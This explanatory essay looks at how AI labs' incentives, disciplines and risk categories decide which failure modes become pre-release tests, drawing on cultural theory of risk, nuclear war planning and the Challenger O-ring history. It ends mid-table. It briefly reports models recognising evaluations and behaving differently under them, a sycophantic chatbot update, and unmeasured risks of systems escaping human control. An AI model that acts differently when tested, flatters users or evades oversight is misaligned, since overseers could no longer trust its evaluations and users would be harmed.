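# How the Culture of AI Labs Shapes Which Failures Get Measured

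## How a possible failure becomes a test in an AI lab

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before they release it. An evaluation is a planned test of how a model behaves or what it can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. For a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing the tests it ran. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes pre-release testing as the core empirical method for gauging the safety of the most advanced systems.

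Labs test for some failure modes (recognizable ways an AI system goes wrong or does harm) much more than for others, and not all the gaps are due to ignorance. A lab can run hundreds of tests and still miss a failure that its own staff had discussed, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Much has to happen before a worry that employees share becomes a test that can delay a launch. Some explanations of why it doesn't happen concern what the lab rewards, how its staff were trained, and which risks already have a name there. Others concern the failures themselves, which may be hard to measure or may matter less.

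### Five steps

A failure mode can affect a release only after five things have happened:

1. Someone names it, so that scattered odd replies become instances of one problem.
2. Someone turns it into a task with a score.
3. The lab assigns staff, computing time and money to the test.
4. The testers report the result, inside the company or in public.
5. A bad result can block the launch.

Labs often name a failure after it has happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying out a model built for long-running tasks met failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations from the incidents. A failure cannot become a test this way if users have met it many times but nobody has connected the cases.

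Naming a possible failure does not provide a way to measure it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of the ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 computing papers and matched them to a published list of harms. About 90 percent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The researchers found none for technology-facilitated violence, cultural harm or political harm, all of which were on the list. Their review covers academic papers, mostly from 2017 to August 2023, so it shows which ready-made measures exist, not which ones labs run today. Availability still matters because, according to earlier work the researchers cite, practitioners tend to choose measures based on convenience, precedent and the tools at hand.

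Someone then has to build the test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that each new kind of bad behavior needs a new evaluation, which takes time and labor and depends on "knowing what harms to measure". This work recurs, because an evaluation stops distinguishing between models once they score near the top, and someone has to build a harder one.

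Reporting is uneven. OpenAI said in 2025 that it writes system cards for "big new launches", which leaves smaller updates without one. In September 2026 it added a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

A launch-blocking test is one where a bad result can stop a release and is not just recorded. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the clearest example. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks. People still make the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A score without a threshold gives these people little to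 act on, and Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of their 791 measures.

### The tests and what they can detect

OpenAI's May 2025 account of its release process separates the tests that could stop a launch from those that could not.

The broadest group is offline evaluations, which staff run on stored datasets before any user sees the model. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat and good at detecting a drop in a skill that someone has already thought to score, but they miss any behavior that no dataset covers.

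In an expert spot check, experienced model designers talk with a new model at length and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" internally. A good tester can notice a problem before anyone has a word for it. But a few people cannot hold enough conversations to estimate how often the problem happens, and their sense that something "feels off" is hard to weigh against good test scores.

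Safety evaluations check the model against a minimum standard. In 2025, the OpenAI evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, it added red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. It also tested for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a release. A test that starts from an attacker with a harmful request tends to miss harm to an ordinary user in an ordinary conversation.

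The last check is a small A/B test in which some users get the new model. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the old model. The test uses real conversations, but it measures what users like, and a user may like a reply that harms them. A short trial will also miss damage that takes months to build up.

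OpenAI has since added a method that, like an A/B test, uses realistic conversations, but doesn't expose anyone to the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. In 13 cases, the true rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and its successor. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's standing set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the old model's rates would continue.

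The simulation also eases a common problem with scripted tests. Models can often tell them from real use and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5 percent of the real conversations.

### An invented example

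Suppose that a chatbot now and then urges people who describe a family quarrel to break off all contact with the relative. The case is invented, and so are its numbers. The chatbot does this in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and before release the lab tries 500 prompts that resemble everyday use. Each conversation has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of going well, so the chance that all 500 go well is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.78$$

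The test misses the failure about 78 percent of the time. After release the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and one in 2,000 of them, or 5,000 a day, contains the bad advice. The lab would need to test about 6,000 conversations before release to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case, and a single case is easy to dismiss as a fluke.

Real rates can be lower still. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 3,100. They had forecast 10.6 per 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests.

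That calculation assumes the prompts are a fair sample of ordinary use. Someone who suspects the failure will instead write 500 prompts about family quarrels, and if the chatbot gives the bad advice in 1 of 20 of those, the test is almost certain to catch it. OpenAI's difficult prompts, which work this way, drew harassing replies from GPT-5.4 about 21 percent of the time, compared with roughly 63 in 100,000 replies in everyday use. Rarity is therefore an obstacle mostly for failures that nobody has identified. Even a targeted set of prompts can miss a growing problem. The set for extremism recorded no failures for any of four successive GPT-5 models, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

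The family-quarrel failure could be lost at any of the five steps. Support staff might file the complaints under "bad advice", so nobody sees a pattern. If somebody does, two graders may disagree over whether "leave and don't go back" is a failure when the relative is violent, and the team may measure politeness instead because it can't agree on a scoring rule. One engineer might solve that problem but then move to a cybersecurity evaluation with a nearer deadline. The test might run and show a failure rate of 5 percent, but the figure stays on an internal page because the release is a minor update with no system card. Finally, the figure might reach the launch meeting, but the model ships because no one has ever said what rate would be too high and the A/B test shows that users enjoyed the advice.

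### Three parts of institutional culture

Institutional culture means the incentives, professional habits and shared categories that make some questions routine in an organization and others rare. Any of these could have determined the outcome in the invented lab, even though nobody there acted in bad faith.

Incentives are what the company and its employees stand to gain or lose, such as revenue, a launch date, legal exposure, a publication or a promotion. They most strongly affect staffing, what the company publishes and whether it will delay a product.

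People's disciplinary training gives them a set of problems and methods. A security engineer looks for an attacker. A machine-learning researcher wants a large dataset with clear right answers, and a clinical psychologist might ask to follow the same forty users for six months. Each would identify different failures in the same transcripts and build different tests for them.

An organization sorts its risks into shared categories, some of which carry formal duties. A tracked category is a class of risk that a lab's safety framework requires it to measure for each covered model. Tests for failures in a tracked category get a budget and a place in the report more or less automatically, but someone has to argue for testing a failure that falls between two categories.

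### Two rival explanations

The first rival explanation is that some failures are hard to measure whatever a lab's culture. They may be too rare, take months to appear, or depend on a judgment about which reasonable people differ. Concern about a failure also doesn't guarantee a good test for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, a danger that many people in the industry take very seriously. She adds that results on the available tests are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

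The other is severity. A lab has few evaluators and ought to spend their time where the expected harm is greatest. If there were, say, a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year that a model would help someone start an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and a manager would be right to put that risk ahead of bad advice about relatives. On this view, the emphasis on malicious users in OpenAI's blocking tests reflects a sound ranking. But a staff with security training and a company worried about headlines would probably produce the same emphasis, so a list of tests cannot show by itself which explanation is right.

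Other evidence can help show why a lab doesn't test for a failure. If the reason is difficulty, outsiders should struggle to score the failure too, so difficulty explains little when academics have published a cheap, workable test and a rich lab ignores it for years. If the lab made a considered ranking, there should be records of someone comparing the harms, and the ranking should change when new evidence of harm arrives. If the reason is culture, labs with similar models but different staff or business pressures will test for different things, and a new hire or a new heading on the risk list will bring new tests even though the failure has become neither easier to measure nor more harmful. Timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lab that adds a test just after a scandal may be protecting its reputation or may have learned how bad the failure is.

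The explanations are also not fully separate. A failure may be hard to measure today because few people have tried, and effort can make measurement easier. Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast rare behaviors at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 alone that apply rare-event methods to language models. When Williams and colleagues first simulated the software tools that coding agents use, a model asked to pick the genuine session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. Better source material for the simulator raised the figure to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Judgments of severity also depend on measurement, because a lab that has never counted a harm has to guess its size when ranking priorities.

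The companies hold most of the records that would decide between these explanations. In November 2026 the research group Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. Notes on the tests that OpenAI considered but never built would be even more informative.

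## 1966–2026: The cultural theory of risk and how it fared in tests

The cultural theory of risk is the best-known anthropological explanation of why a group fears some dangers and overlooks others. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas began to develop it in the 1960s. According to the theory, a group's social organization shapes which dangers its members take seriously. Psychologists later tested it with questionnaires, and it did poorly at explaining what individuals fear. The questionnaires provide much less evidence about organizations, which matter more for understanding AI labs.

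### From dirt to risk

In *Purity and Danger* (1966), Douglas asked why societies treat some things that do no obvious harm as polluting. She started with dirt, which she described as matter out of place. Shoes on a dining table are dirty only because people have a rule about where shoes belong.

Douglas applied the idea to the food laws in Leviticus, where proper livestock chew the cud and have cloven hooves. The pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, and Douglas argued that it was unclean because it did not fit any class, not because it carried parasites. She later doubted this reading but kept the general argument that ideas of pollution protect a group's classifications. People who believe that breaking a rule brings disease have a reason to obey it when nobody is watching, and when disease comes they can blame whoever broke the rule.

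Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended the argument to modern hazards in *Risk and Culture* (1982). People can't attend to everything that could hurt them, so every society has to choose which dangers to worry about. Douglas and Wildavsky held that physical evidence alone doesn't settle that choice. Their main case was the American environmental movement. A voluntary group without ranks is hard to hold together because members can leave, and a hidden, irreversible threat from big companies or the government gives them a reason to stay. Wildavsky's essay *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, from the same year, opens with a policy definition of pollution as any substance or condition that people believe threatens health or economic welfare. Under that definition, two groups can disagree about whether the same chimney pollutes.

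### Grid and group

Douglas compared forms of social life along two dimensions. Group is how far a person belongs to a bounded unit that makes choices for its members. Grid is how far outside rules and roles fix what a person may do. A soldier in barracks is high on both, and a freelance trader is low on both. Combining high and low values gives four ways of life. *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) describes them roughly as follows.

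| Way of life | Group | Grid | Dangers it stresses | How it prefers to manage risk | View of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | Threats to social order, such as crime | Expert committees and universal standards | Forgiving up to a limit |
| Egalitarianism | High | Low | Irreversible catastrophes and technologies run by powerful, secretive institutions | Public participation | Fragile |
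| Individualism | Low | Low | Limits on free bargaining, such as business regulation | Cost-benefit analysis | Resilient |
| Fatalism | Low | High | None in particular, since outcomes are luck | Accepting what others impose | Random |

The theory is about social relations as much as beliefs. Living under ranks and fixed roles makes a hierarchical view of the world seem natural, and that view in turn justifies the ranks.

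Douglas turned to organizations more directly in *How Institutions Think* (1986). She argued that institutions, though they have no minds of their own, give their members ready-made categories, and that people who use these categories rarely notice that they could sort things differently. Institutions also affect what people remember. In one of her examples, the Nuer of southern Sudan remember the ancestors through whom they claim cattle at marriages and forget many of the others. In another, scholars repeatedly lost and rediscovered the voting paradoxes that Condorcet had described in the eighteenth century, until economists had a use for them. The support staff in the invented lab were forgetting in the same way when they filed complaints about family quarrels under "bad advice", even though they kept every complaint.

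### What the surveys found

Karl Dake, who worked with Wildavsky at Berkeley, turned the theory into a questionnaire. He wrote statements about society, such as "people with more ability should earn more", and scored people on each way of life by how much they agreed with the statements. He then asked Californians how serious they found 36 public problems. According to Marris and colleagues, the results broadly followed the theory. Egalitarians worried more about technology and the environment, hierarchists about social deviance, and individualists about economic trouble. But the correlations were not very high, and people who scored high on hierarchy also tended to score high on individualism.

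A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance (the spread in one set of scores) that the other set accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 therefore explains 9 percent:

$$r^2 = 0.3^2 = 0.09$$

Suppose that egalitarianism and worry about nuclear power correlate at 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. Egalitarianism then accounts for 9 percent of the variation in worry, and the other 91 percent comes from other causes and measurement error. Of 100 people in the more egalitarian half of the population, about 60 will be in the more worried half, compared with 50 by chance. That difference could help a campaign decide whom to mail, but it is a poor guide to what any one person fears.

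By the late 1990s, researchers using Dake's scales, mostly in Europe, had explained only about 5 percent of the variance in perceived risk. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) tested whether the original American scales would explain more in the United States, using 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. Participants rated their concern about Dake's 36 problems and also rated 51 other risks. The correlations between worldviews and concern about the 36 problems closely matched those Dake had published. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice, but only at 0.29 with concern about nuclear energy. On average, the worldview scales together explained 9.3 percent of the variance in concerns and 3.4 percent of the variance in risk ratings. They explained the most on political subjects such as poverty and civil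 liberties, which is a problem for the theory because much of its appeal comes from disputes over technology.

Sjöberg found that people's general tendency to see risks and problems everywhere was a much stronger predictor. Combined with trust and general dissatisfaction, it explained about 36 percent of the variance in concerns and 48 percent in risk ratings. Adding the worldview scales raised the figure for risk ratings by less than one percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses a person's ratings of fifty risks to predict the same person's rating of another, but it still leaves little for worldviews to explain.

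A larger French survey gave similar results. In *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) analyzed interviews with a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 risks. The highest correlation was 0.20, between hierarchy and feeling personally at risk from terrorism. Worldviews never explained more than 6.3 percent of the variance, although for 16 of the 20 risks they improved on predictions from age, sex, class and similar facts.

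Marris and colleagues found equally weak correlations but drew a more hopeful conclusion about the theory. They interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 risks. No worldview explained more than about 11 percent of the variance in the ratings of any risk, whereas qualities of the risks, such as how much dread they inspire, explained up to 50 percent. But 18 of the 25 predictions the researchers had made from the theory held. Of the 260 correlations they calculated, 77 were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 13. The 77 are not independent, because the researchers asked about each risk in five ways and the answers overlapped. The ratings for deaths and for injuries, for example, were almost interchangeable.

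In the Norwich study, egalitarians rated car driving as a greater risk than others did only when asked about harm to things other than people, or about how acceptable the risk was. Individualists seemed to think of driving in terms of crashes, and egalitarians in terms of exhaust fumes and new roads. People who agree that cars are worth studying can therefore still choose to measure different harms.

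The two camps also interpreted the statistics differently. Sjöberg objected that Marris and colleagues stressed the largest share of variance the scales explained, when the average was more informative, and concluded that "Cultural Theory simply is wrong". He thought better questionnaires would not save the theory, because correcting for their unreliability raises the explained variance only from 5 to 7 percent. In 1996, replying to an earlier report in which Sjöberg made much the same case, Marris and colleagues had argued that dread predicts perceived risk so well because the two are nearly the same thing, while none of the worldview questions mentions risk, health or technology. That is a good reason to expect low correlations and to take the overall pattern seriously, but it doesn't make worldviews a major cause of what people fear.

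The legal scholar Dan Kahan reworked the theory as cultural cognition. He placed people on two continuous scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, and proposed that people form beliefs about danger that protect identities they value. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan and colleagues applied this idea to the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to fear many risks less than women and minorities do. They traced the effect to cultural norms that give different roles to different races and sexes. For example, a man whose standing among his neighbors depends on owning guns has a reason to doubt that guns are dangerous, while his wife may share his outlook but have less at stake. A single correlation between worldview and fear across the whole population would obscure that difference.

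Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* argues that his version is no less useful for departing from Douglas and Wildavsky if it explains why people disagree about risk. That seems right, but it also means that evidence for cultural cognition is not automatically evidence for grid and group.

### Objections and replies

Critics can accuse the theory of circularity. If a researcher calls a group egalitarian because it fears industrial pollution, its egalitarianism cannot explain that fear. Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying the group by its ranks and boundaries before looking at its fears.

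Marris and colleagues tried this with a second sample of 70 people from three local organizations. They expected a network of radical environmentalists to be egalitarian, adult Scout volunteers to be hierarchical, and people starting businesses through the Chamber of Commerce to be individualist. The questionnaire classed 85 percent of the environmentalists as clear egalitarians, but only 22 percent of the Scout volunteers as clear hierarchists. These two groups differed significantly on nine of the 13 risks, largely as predicted. The business founders shared no particular worldview. The researchers suggested afterward that the founders were not committed entrepreneurs, since many had lost jobs or taken start-up subsidies. That may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if its failed predictions can be explained away like this. The survey also could not establish whether the environmental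 network had changed its members' views or people with those views had joined it.

Many people also fit no single type. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan could assign only 32 percent of 129 respondents to a single way of life in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (1998), the published version of the Norwich study. They proposed treating the four ways of life as extreme positions. Michael Thompson, another cultural theorist, argues instead that people move between ways of life, so an engineer may accept ranks at work and reject them in a housing cooperative. Douglas leaned toward a more stable version, in which people seek out the same kind of organization throughout their lives. If Thompson is right, a doorstep interview cannot show how the engineer thinks at work. Researchers can test Thompson's version only if they predict which setting should bring out which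 view.

Philosophers of social science object to functional explanation because the fact that a belief helps hold a group together does not explain why anyone holds it. In *How Institutions Think*, Douglas answered by describing a feedback loop. When members can easily leave, leaders are weak, and one of their few ways to control a rival is to accuse the rival of betraying the group to outsiders. Each accusation sustains the belief in an outside enemy, and that belief strengthens the boundary around the group, though nobody planned it. The loop explains how the mechanism could work, but finding out whether a particular group works this way requires observing it.

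The last objection is that the theory may seem to imply relativism, because if every group selects its dangers to suit its way of life, no fear is better founded than another. Douglas denied this, insisting that dangers are real and that the theory explains which of them become matters of blame and politics. But the theory contains no measure of harm, so it can suggest why a group neglects a danger without showing whether the neglect is a mistake. It should also explain a company's confidence in its product as readily as a protester's fear of it.

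### Individual attitudes and institutions

The surveys test a theory of individual attitudes, that people with different worldviews fear different things. The 1986 book contains a theory of institutions, in which an organization's categories and procedures direct what its members notice, record and forget. For example, a person with no distinctive worldview could join a hospital and learn to report only the accidents it has a form for.

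Douglas argued that questionnaires given to individuals would always miss the social side of risk. Brenot and colleagues likewise presented their weak results as a test of Dake's method, whose failure "need not imply rejection of the theory". That defense leaves the institutional theory without much statistical support. Even the comparison of the three Norwich organizations measured members' opinions, not what the organizations chose to investigate. Most of the positive evidence comes from fieldwork and group discussions, including a 1986 study by the anthropologist Steve Rayner of how hospitals manage radiation hazards. In *Cultural Theory and Risk*, Tansey and O'Riordan conclude that the theory is still useful but that its role needs rethinking as public deliberation becomes more important in decisions about risk.

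A researcher testing the institutional theory would have to compare organizations that face the same hazards under different internal rules, and count what each one records. Following one organization through a change in its rules would be a better test.

### Public worry about AI

A recent analysis brings the theory to AI, though through public opinion. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used answers that 5,255 American adults gave to the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, in August 2024. A statistical method sorted the respondents into classes by their answers to nine questions about AI, on subjects such as bias, privacy, job losses and regulation. The best solution had four:

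- "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 percent) were mostly very concerned.
- "Extreme Alarm" (29.1 percent) were extremely concerned about nearly everything.
- "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 percent) were somewhat concerned.
- "AI Ambivalent" (10.6 percent) had mixed views and trusted AI the most.

Rafe and colleagues then compared the classes' views on road safety. The most alarmed class rated all six driving hazards in the survey, including speeding and drunk driving, as the most serious. The researchers take this as evidence for cultural theory, arguing that a person's worldview shapes their fears in separate areas of life.

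The survey's four classes are weak evidence for Douglas's four ways of life, because the survey included no questions about grid or group and the matching number alone does not connect the two. The theory predicts that people will worry about some dangers and not others, as when hierarchists worry about crime and egalitarians about nuclear reactors. People who worry more about both AI and speeding seem closer to Sjöberg's finding that some people rate every problem as worse.

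One exception to the pattern is that the Moderate Skeptics, not the Extreme Alarm class, rated human drivers most favorably relative to AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust of AI, but that explanation fits poorly with their own figures. About 79 percent of the Extreme Alarm class distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 46 percent of the Moderate Skeptics. Age, sex, party and other background facts did little to predict which class a person belonged to. The study therefore gives a useful picture of public concern but doesn't strengthen or weaken the cultural theory much.

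### What the theory would predict for an AI lab

The predictions below are inferences from the theory, not findings. The surveys covered members of the public, such as Norwich residents, whose opinions are not evidence of how a lab spends its evaluation budget.

A large lab probably contains all four ways of life. The staff who run a safety framework, with its fixed categories, committees and approvals, are high on both grid and group. The theory predicts that they will concentrate on attackers and rule-breakers, trust thresholds set by experts, and struggle with failures that fit none of the categories. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests of 2025 fit this prediction, since they dealt mostly with malicious users.

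A product team competing for customers is closer to individualism. In Norwich, individualists showed little concern about drinking and driving, and Marris and colleagues suggested that individualists see these as risks people choose for themselves. A product team might likewise think a user who enjoys flattery has chosen it, and measure whether the user is satisfied. A close-knit research group of equals with a shared mission would look for hidden and irreversible catastrophe, as the environmentalists in *Risk and Culture* did. Contract workers who grade a model's answers under detailed instructions have high grid and low group. They may be the first to see a strange failure but not report it, because they expect no one to act.

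A match between these predictions and a lab's current tests would be weak evidence for the theory, because ranking risks by expected harm could produce the same tests. A reorganization would allow a better comparison. Suppose a lab moved a flat research group into a department with ranks and formal approvals, and kept the same people, models and budget. The theory predicts that the group's new tests would shift toward attackers and rule violations even without new evidence of harm. Researchers could look for this shift through fieldwork like that already done in the AI safety community, provided they recorded the group's structure before looking at its tests.

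## 1986–2004: Organizations that measured one danger and missed another

An organization's memos, test reports and coding manuals are better evidence of what its staff overlooked than a survey of public attitudes is. Lynn Eden, Diane Vaughan, and Geoffrey Bowker with Susan Leigh Star used such records to work out how capable professionals could measure one thing carefully and miss another that mattered as much.

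### Blast and fire in nuclear war plans

A nuclear explosion destroys a city mainly through blast and fire. The blast, a wave of compressed air, knocks buildings down. Heat from the fireball starts fires that can merge into a firestorm, which is strong enough to draw in its own winds. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford historian Eden asked why American war planners had calculated blast damage in detail for decades but left out fire damage. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified documents relevant to her answer.

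The omission mattered more as weapons grew. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, *W*. In clear air, the distance at which heat reaches a given level grows with roughly the square root:

$$r_{\text{blast}} \propto W^{1/3}, \qquad r_{\text{heat}} \propto W^{1/2}$$

A 300-kiloton bomb has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By these rules, it would knock down buildings over about 7 times the area but could start fires over as much as 20 times the area. The fire figure is an upper limit because haze absorbs heat and larger bombs release it more slowly. Burr reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that firestorms double the damage from modern weapons.

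Eden attributes the omission to an organizational frame, an organization's settled way of defining its problem. Her definition, quoted in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006), covers what counts as a problem, how people represent it, which strategies they use and what they require of a solution. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) adds that her analysis starts from an organization's history and goals, which lead it to recruit some kinds of expert and not others. Frames are easier to study than Douglas's ways of life because a researcher can check hiring and budgets.

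The American focus on blast is older than the atomic bomb. In the 1930s American air doctrine favored precise attacks on factories and other key targets, and high explosives suited that purpose. The British, who bombed whole cities at night, came to prefer incendiaries. American bombers burned Japanese cities too in 1945, but after the war Air Force intelligence kept rating targets by how much blast they could withstand. The physicist Harold Brode studied blast for decades before he turned to fire. In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brode (2005) writes that civil engineers who understood how structures move under force helped develop the targeting methods, but no comparable experts on fire took part. He also notes that some of the surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed that fire damage interfered with their assessment of blast.

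By the early 1950s the analysts had a Vulnerability Number system, which predicted blast damage to each type of target with considerable accuracy. Nuclear tests then supplied more blast data. For a test called Annie in March 1953, the staff built wooden houses in the Nevada desert. To keep them from burning, they painted the outside white, hung metal blinds, used asbestos-cement shingles and left out gas and electricity. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of blast, but the houses would provide almost no information about fire. In *Whole World on Fire*, Cunningham (2005) quotes a passage from Eden's book in which the physicist Theodore Postol complains that structures were burning down while the testers worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

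Funding and expertise in blast research grew together. Good data made blast predictions more reliable, which gave planners more reason to use them and to pay for more research. Fire research had no comparable group using its results and funding further work.

Outsiders objected repeatedly. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, told senior officials to expect a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion. In 1957 a naval officer at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that a Pentagon study had found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects, and that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. In late 1960 the secretary of defense, the head of the Navy and President Eisenhower's science adviser all criticized the first unified nuclear war plan for counting only blast. The planning staff answered in June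 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and made no change.

In the late 1970s Brode began calculating fire damage from basic physics, and the Defense Nuclear Agency later funded this research. By 1983 he and Richard Small had written that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". The planning staff stopped the research in the early 1990s anyway. Its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, told Eden that "fire is gravy", something that adds to the damage but doesn't need to be measured.

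Eden takes this history to show that fire looked unpredictable partly because so few people had been paid to predict it. A small team with a few years' funding had produced a method for predicting fire, which planners had dismissed for three decades. Brode agrees that an equal early effort on fire might have changed the first targeting plans, though he admits he has a stake in the question.

### Whether fire was simply harder to predict

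Eden's critics think she underrates the physics. In a hostile review titled *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) argues that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and he sees only ordinary government inertia before then. He also accuses her of alleging a conspiracy. Eden (2005) denies this in her reply, *Book Review on Fire*, saying she wrote about professionals whose focus on some problems kept them from seeing others.

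A more damaging objection to the claim that planners neglected fire comes from specialists in weapons effects. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, say that fire got less attention because it was difficult to quantify, whereas blast calculations need less detail about the target. They add that planners had a reason to include fire, since each weapon would then count as more effective. Several multiyear attempts to build a prediction tool followed, but they were "all judged failures". The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (reproduced by Atomic Archive), likewise called mass fire an "intensely studied" possibility whose probability no one could estimate.

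Recent research partly supports the critics. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that models of fire spread often predict real fires poorly, and that detonations are unlikely to cause a mass fire every time. One criterion it cites for a firestorm is at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, while a 1991 study put American cities at 14 to 21. But that criterion comes from an estimate of 39 for Hiroshima, the lowest figure among a handful of wartime firestorms, so it doesn't show that a city with less fuel would escape a firestorm.

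Fire probably is harder to predict than blast, and Brode's claim of equal reliability now looks too strong. But that difficulty does not justify leaving fire out, which set its damage at zero, a figure everyone who had seen Hiroshima knew to be wrong. Frankel and colleagues themselves say that a useful statistical estimate of fire damage is possible even if predictions for single targets are not. Assuming zero is cautious for an officer who must be sure of destroying a bunker, but it underestimates how many civilians would die and overestimates how many weapons are enough. The frame explains why planners kept an assumption suited to the officer's purpose when presidents and their advisers were asking about civilian deaths and the number of weapons needed.

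The incentives are less clear. Leaving fire out raised the number of weapons the Air Force appeared to need, but counting it would have made each weapon look more effective. Hughes suggests that officials left fire out because they found firestorms too horrible to contemplate or feared the public would. Eden looked for evidence of this and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the people who did the calculations, though she acknowledges that a study of high-ranking officers might find more.

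Eden's account also rests on one country. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked how British and Russian planners had handled fire, and Eden replied that she had inquired but had no clear answer. If Soviet planners, with a different history of bombing and different experts, also left fire out, the difficulty of predicting fire damage would become the better explanation. Hindsight is less of a problem than in most studies of failure, because no nuclear war has shown who was right. But Eden had to take a side in an unsettled scientific dispute. She defends her history by noting that she believed the losing side, so she could not be attributing a side's success to its being correct.

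### O-rings and acceptable risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal each joint.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records to argue that engineers and managers had broken no rules and had together come to see O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. She called this process the normalization of deviance. She told Times Higher Education that behavior outsiders would regard as deviant can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organization. Her account differed from the usual one, in which managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overruled their engineers.

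Each cycle began when a test or flight produced a sign of danger, which staff formally recorded. Engineers analyzed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next sign came, reviewers compared it with the damage they had last accepted rather than with the original design, which had allowed for no damage.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
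|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened slightly under pressure, when the design said it would close | Acceptable, because the second ring was a backup |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inch | Change the putty that shielded the rings and keep flying |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | Reclassify the joint as having no assured backup, then waive the requirement for one |
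| February 1984 | More erosion of first rings | Acceptable, because a ring with 0.095 inch removed had still sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past a first ring after a launch with the rings at 53°F | Acceptable, though it could happen again |
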